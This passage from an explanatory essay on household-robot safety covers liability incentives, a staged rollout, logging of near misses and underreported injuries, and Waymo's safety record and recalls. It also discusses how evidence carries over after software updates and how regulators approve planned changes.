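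This incentive is easy to estimate. At the Commission's limit for level 3 injuries, 10,000 robots would cause about one such scald over their working lives. If that scald costs the maker $500,000, the expected damages are $50 per robot. For a robot ten times as dangerous, they would be $500, so the maker could save money by spending up to $450 per robot to bring it within the limit. That would easily pay for a self-closing lid. But if only one injured person in five brings a successful claim, the saving falls to $90, and a better scanner may no longer seem worthwhile.

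The EU directive also generally lets a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may limit this defence. Makers of learned controllers are likely to use it. A court would then have to decide whether the failure was undiscoverable or the maker had not tested in enough homes.

Compulsory outside assessment seems justified for a robot that can fall on a child or carry hot drinks, wherever a few weeks of testing can expose a gross danger. Those tests would cover its worst-case impacts, falls and safeguards, and include several hundred thousand practice deliveries. A robotic vacuum can do much less damage, so self-assessment and liability are probably enough. In either case, liability works only if the company can pay damages, which is a reason to require makers of the more dangerous robots to carry insurance.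 Insurers have almost no claims history for household humanoids, so they would have to set their first premiums from the same test results that an approval body would examine.

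## Releasing in stages, monitoring the field and handling updates

When the maker approves the release, its robots have worked for thousands of hours, but its safety claims cover millions. The remaining hours will happen in customers' homes, whether or not anyone plans for it. In a *staged release*, the maker deploys the robots to more households in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. A fault that testing missed then reaches 50 households before it can reach 10,000.

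### Four stages for the tea robot

The version that could be approved for release has a wheeled base and is not allowed to carry hot drinks. Suppose each robot works two hours a day. This is half the time assumed for its design life, because many owners will use it less than they could.

| Stage | Robots and duration | Hours of use | Highest injury rate not ruled out if nobody is hurt | Rule for continuing |
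|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff homes | 50 for three months | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 hours | No level 2 injury, and an explanation for every near miss |
| Supervised customers | 200 for six months | 72,000 | 1 in 24,000 hours | No level 2 injury and at most one level 1 injury |
| Unsupervised customers, restricted tasks | 2,000 for a year | 1.46 million | 1 in 490,000 hours | At most one level 2 injury, with its cause found and fixed |
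| Wider use | 10,000, year after year | 7.3 million a year | 1 in 2.4 million hours after a year | Fewer than three level 2 injuries a year |

At every stage, a single level 3 or 4 injury stops all the robots until the maker knows the cause.

The other limits follow from the claims. With one level 1 injury in 72,000 hours, the maker can barely support its level 1 limit of one in 14,600 hours. In the third stage, a robot that barely met its level 2 collision claim would have less than a 2% chance of causing two level 2 collision injuries, so a second injury is strong evidence that the claim is false. In wider use, the same robot would reach three of these injuries in about 8% of years, and a robot with five times the injury rate would do so in 87%.

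In the second stage, a trained supervisor watches a single robot and can stop it. At $30 an hour, this supervision costs about $2.2 million. The maker has to count every intervention, as in the earlier trials.

Even with this schedule, verification would not be complete before wide release. The level 2 collision claim requires about 22 million hours without an injury, which 10,000 robots would take three years to collect. Adding hot drinks later would create a new task with its own claim, so the release of that task should start again in staff homes.

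A maker also needs a plan for returning to an earlier stage, as the robotaxi company Waymo did in November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides after a series of failures but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Testing on people who did not agree

Critics object that staged release uses the public as test subjects, and they are partly right. The third and fourth stages exist because nobody can measure rare injuries in advance, and some of the people exposed will be children.

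Staging a release makes sense because any new product exposes people to unknown risks, and selling 10,000 robots at once would expose more people. But staging doesn't justify releasing a robot whose known risks are still too high. Before the first customer stage, the maker should have evidence that the risk from every severe hazard it knows about is acceptably low. It should use the stages to look for hazards it doesn't know about.

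An adult owner can agree to failed chores, broken crockery, recording and perhaps a few bruises. Parents normally decide for their children, but only within limits. American rules for federally funded research, for example, let parents enrol a child in a study that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is small and an ethics board approves. Selling a robot is not research under those rules, so no board reviews it. A visiting neighbour or grandchild has not agreed to any of this, and a clause in the owner's contract cannot change that. The EU's revised liability rules prevent a maker from using any contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

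The maker could restrict the early stages to homes without young children, but then toddlers would first meet the robot in the widest stage, with the least supervision. It would be better to include some families early under stricter conditions. At first the robot could stay docked whenever a child is awake. Later it could move at reduced speed with a supervisor in the room. Visitors need a stop button that works without an account or an app, and a light that shows when the robot is about to move.

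### What to record in each home

An injury count means little without knowing how many hours the robot operated and how many deliveries it made. The robot should log how long it moved, which tasks it did, which software version was running and whether a person was controlling it. It should also count how often the most important situations occur, such as a child being within reach of its arm.

Injuries are too rare to guide the early stages, so the maker also needs a definition of a *near miss* that software can apply in the same way in every home. For the tea robot, any of these could count:

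- The robot comes within 30 cm of a person at more than 0.3 m/s.
- An independent safeguard stops it.
- The weight in its hand drops suddenly, which suggests a spill or a fall.
- It touches something with more than half the permitted force.
- Someone presses the stop button.

Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. A maker that logged only injuries would have no record of such an event. The maker should also define a near miss before release and keep that definition. If it changes the threshold from 30 cm to 20 cm halfway through, the number of recorded near misses will fall without the robot becoming any safer.

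The log can miss the same hazards that the controller misses. If the robot's cameras fail to detect a crawling child, software that relies on those cameras will not record a near miss. Force sensors, motor currents and the laser scanner give a partly independent record. Staff can also review randomly chosen minutes of video from homes that have agreed to it. Most households will not want a company to watch their living room, so a reasonable default is to upload only numerical data and keep the last 30 seconds of video on the robot, which the owner can release after an incident.

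### Injuries that nobody reports

Suppose the 10,000 robots injure someone once per million hours. In a year they run 7.3 million hours and cause about seven injuries. If owners report one injury in ten, the maker should expect 0.73 reports, and the chance that it receives none is

e^(−0.73) ≈ 48%

The maker would then have an almost even chance of receiving no injury reports in a year. If it assumed that no reports meant no injuries, it would calculate an upper bound of 0.41 injuries per million hours. With a reporting rate r, the bound after n hours without a report is 3/(r × n), which here gives 4.1 per million hours, ten times as high.

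Underreporting also weakens stopping rules. A robot that causes level 2 injuries at five times the claimed rate would cause about five a year. If only one in ten is reported, the chance of reaching the limit of three falls from 87% to 1.4%.

The maker can estimate r by comparing two sources. Suppose it finds 40 injuries in a year by following up the logs by telephone. Owners report ten injuries, four of which are among the 40. The owners therefore reported 10% of the logged injuries, so their ten reports suggest about 100 injuries in total. This assumes that the two sources are independent, but they probably are not, because a hard blow is more likely both to trigger the log and to make the owner complain. The true total would then be higher than 100. Calling a random sample of owners every month to ask about injuries would provide a third source.

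### What the official systems catch

In the United States, makers, importers and retailers have to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first. Consumers can report directly through a public website. But companies don't have to report routine hours of use or near misses, and the law restricts what the Commission may publish about a named company without notifying it first.

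The duty also depends on the company recognising a pattern and admitting it. In December 2018, customers began telling Peloton, an American maker of exercise equipment, that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects underneath it. By the time Peloton told the Commission, it had more than 150 reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. It recalled about 125,000 treadmills in May 2021 and later agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, partly for reporting late.

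The Commission also collects records from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments. This catches injuries that nobody reports to a maker, and it works well for common products. It is much less reliable for a new robot, because the sample covers only about one emergency department in 50. If all seven of the injured people went to hospital, there would be about an 86% chance that none of them appeared in the sample. Hospital staff may also write "burn from hot tea" without mentioning that a robot was carrying the cup.

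In the European Union, according to Osborne Clarke, makers must continuously monitor the safety of their consumer products and take corrective action where necessary. They must also report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. Safety Gate, the EU's alert system, shares warnings among national authorities and publishes them. An alert appears only after someone has identified a dangerous product, so the absence of one is not evidence of safety. Alerts also don't include hours of use, so they can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

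No system of this kind will reliably detect a fault that injures seven people a year across a continent. Makers have to find such faults in their own logs, so authorities have good reason to require them to publish hours of use and injury counts for each software version.

### What Waymo's record covers

Waymo's driverless cars provide the fullest public record of an AI system acting in the physical world. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower.

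To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo started from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. It also raised the injury-crash figures for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

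An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, supports the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The researchers had to discard about a quarter of the crash reports companies had filed, mostly because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and the others do not volunteer their mileage.

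This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. Yet on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Sataua, three cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

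The good average and the ban are compatible. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars had driven too few miles for a separate result. The incidents also caused no collisions or injuries, so including them would not have changed the injury rate. Only a count of near misses would show the danger of a car driving among road workers before it hits anyone.

The average also hides differences within the city record. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The published table shows 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians but has no separate figure for children. The mileage is still too small for a conclusion about deaths, although it is close to the 275 million miles RAND calculated would be needed even if nobody died.

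The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told *Fortune* that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group, and that recent miles count most because the fleet has grown. Both points are sound, so the 82% describes the programme as a whole better than it describes the version now on the road. Before release, Waymo uses a safety case, not this figure, to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

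### How the faults came to light

Recall notices for household products usually list the hazard, the number of units and the known injuries, but seldom how the fault was found. No recall of a robotic vacuum or mower appears to have a public chronology as detailed as those Waymo files with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

One Waymo recall concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected software as every release from 20 August 2025 up to that of 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the fault and that Waymo intended a later one to fix it. Nobody was hit. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases by late November, so an outside organisation's records helped expose the problem.

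Another recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo changed its operations the same day.

The construction-zone fault took longer to contain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* records that Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April about six cars that had driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, five of them on 19 April. Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that the committee suspended freeway driving in Phoenix. In May, seven more cars entered closed construction areas around San Francisco. Waymo suspended freeway service everywhere on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 cars. The committee had noticed the pattern quickly but had at first suspended freeway driving only where it had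 appeared. When every unit runs the same software, the maker should treat a fault found in one home as present in all of them until it can show otherwise.

Waymo's first software fix did not stop its cars from entering closed lanes. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo returned to freeways in July after updating its software to handle construction zones better. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a recall notice that lists at least eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and Wilkins writes that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. Sataua dates the three entries near Burlingame to 5 November, before that update, so it is unclear whether the second update failed too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo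 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its cars, both for this fault and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo and the authorities acted on all these faults because of particular events, not because the crash rate had risen. The July update also shows that a fix should be judged by failures per closure encountered rather than per mile, because weeks of clean driving are weak evidence if the cars met few closures. Similarly, if a robot has knocked over a toddler and the maker has changed its software, the maker should count how many toddlers the new version has since passed.

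### Why homes have no comparable baseline

Waymo could build its comparison because police forces record crashes and states estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps comparable records of chores in homes. A robot may also do chores that nobody did before, so some of the injuries it causes would not replace injuries caused by people.

The maker can create a baseline by choosing at random which buyers receive their robots first. Those still waiting become a comparison group with similar homes, incomes and interest in robots. Both groups answer the same monthly questions about injuries from any cause.

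Suppose 5,000 households have robots for a year and 5,000 are waiting, with 2.5 people in each. At the rate in the French volunteer study, each group would have about 334 injuries that needed emergency or hospital care. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the robots caused about 76 additional injuries, or one every 48,000 hours. If only burns were counted, about 29 additional burns would be enough, because fewer unrelated injuries would obscure the effect. The comparison can therefore detect a robot that is far more dangerous than claimed, including through harms that nobody thought to log, but it cannot confirm a rate of one injury in millions of hours.

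### What an update invalidates

Every update raises the question of which evidence still applies. The answer depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained learned controller | Delivery, handover and put-down trials; simulated failure rates; clean hours in homes | Force measurements at the hardware's limits; tests of the lid and speed limiter |
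| New code in the speed limiter | Proofs, fault injection and stopping tests | Force measurements at the hardware's limits; lid tests |
| New camera or camera calibration | Everything that relies on the images, including the controller's trials | Tests of the laser scanner and motor cut-off |
| New task, such as hot drinks | The hazard analysis and every test of the new hazard | Tests of parts whose loads and conditions stay the same |

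Before releasing a new version, the maker runs *regression tests*, which check that it still does what the old one did. These tests should cover every failure seen so far, in testing or in homes. Developers will learn to pass a fixed set, so an independent team should keep some of the test scenes secret and replace them regularly.

An update can pass tests based on old failures and still make new failures more common, so the maker also needs to test a random sample of deliveries. If the old version spills once in 1,000 deliveries, the maker needs about 18,500 deliveries with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to two in 1,000. A hundred test robots, each making 20 deliveries an hour, could finish in three working days. A maker that updates its robots monthly could run this test for spills, but not for scalds.

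The new version can also run silently in customers' homes, computing what it would do from the same sensor data while the old version keeps control. Engineers then examine the cases where the two disagree. This works well for a child detector, because its output doesn't change the next image, but less well for a controller. If the new version would have moved a mug to the left and the old version didn't, the cameras can't show what would have happened. The comparison also misses every case where both versions make the same mistake.

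After that, the update should reach customers in steps. If a bad version injures someone every 10,000 hours of use, it would hurt two people a day if installed on all 10,000 robots. On 1% of them, it would hurt someone about every 50 days, and the maker would have time to notice a rise in near misses first.

The maker also needs a *rollback*, a way to return quickly to the previous version. The robot should switch versions only when it is docked and its hands are empty, and the old version has to work with any new calibration files. If the update closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it, so sometimes the safest response is to keep the robot docked. Testers should practise the rollback before every release, including on a robot that loses its internet connection partway through.

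### Carrying clean hours from one version to the next

Regression tests can suggest, but not prove, that a new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old version's record an assessor can still count as evidence for the new one. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version's rate of harm is no higher than the old one's, and the method again assumes the worst case consistent with that statement.

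In the paper's example, 69 million miles without a death were enough to support a claim about the old version of a car. If φ is 100%, all those miles count for the new version, and it needs none of its own. If φ is 99%, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million.

The figures below apply the same formula to a household robot. They assume that the old version has just met the claim of one harmful event per million hours, after 0.83 million hours without a harmful event and with 90% prior confidence that it meets a goal ten times stricter. The lowest plausible rate is again one event per billion hours.

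| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean hours the new version needs | Time for 10,000 robots in homes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 0.24 million | 12 days |
| 95% | 0.91 million | 46 days |
| 80% | 2.2 million | 110 days |

At 95%, the new version already needs more hours than the old one did, because the assessor had 90% confidence from the design that the old version met a strict goal, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse. An assessor who can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, for example because the same simple safeguards still protect people, could start again from there and need only 0.83 million hours.

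A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. At 99% confidence, once the old version has about 1.15 million clean hours, the new one needs none of its own. But beyond about 15.6 million, which the fleet would reach in just over two years, the new version needs its own clean hours again. Such a long clean run suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, and a new version could easily be worse than that, so the 1% doubt then has the most influence on the result.

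Very few makers could justify 99% confidence that an update will not make the robot more dangerous. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a record of successes, a maker would need 98 earlier updates, none of which made the robot more dangerous. With monthly updates, that would take more than eight years. The school-bus recall suggests that even an experienced company can release an update that adds a fault.

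### Approving changes in advance

Requiring outside assessment of every update would delay safety fixes, but without any outside assessment, the robots in people's homes would soon differ greatly from the one that was approved. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration uses a compromise called the *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application.

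For the tea robot, a plan might allow retraining on data from more homes, as long as speed, force and tasks stay the same. It would set the number of paired deliveries, the highest acceptable spill rate, the steps of the rollout and the near-miss rate that triggers a rollback. Higher speeds or hot drinks would need a new assessment. The outside body would then focus on the tests that every version must pass instead of on each version, so a weak test would let through one bad update after another.

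No equivalent authorisation exists for household robots, but European law takes a similar approach. Under the Machinery Regulation, a *substantial modification* is a physical or digital change after sale that the maker did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's duties and has to assess the product again. An update that the maker planned from the start does not count as a substantial modification. But Osborne Clarke note that the safety documentation for robots with self-evolving behaviour has to cover reasonably foreseeable future states as well as current abilities.

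Makers could abuse the word "planned". A maker could write that it intends to "improve the robot's household skills" and then treat any later model as planned, including one that has the robot start pouring boiling water. An assessor should accept a planned change only if the documents name the tasks, speeds and forces it may affect and the test it has to pass. The liability rules also give makers some reason to limit and test updates, because a maker that controls its robot's updates remains liable for defects they introduce after sale.
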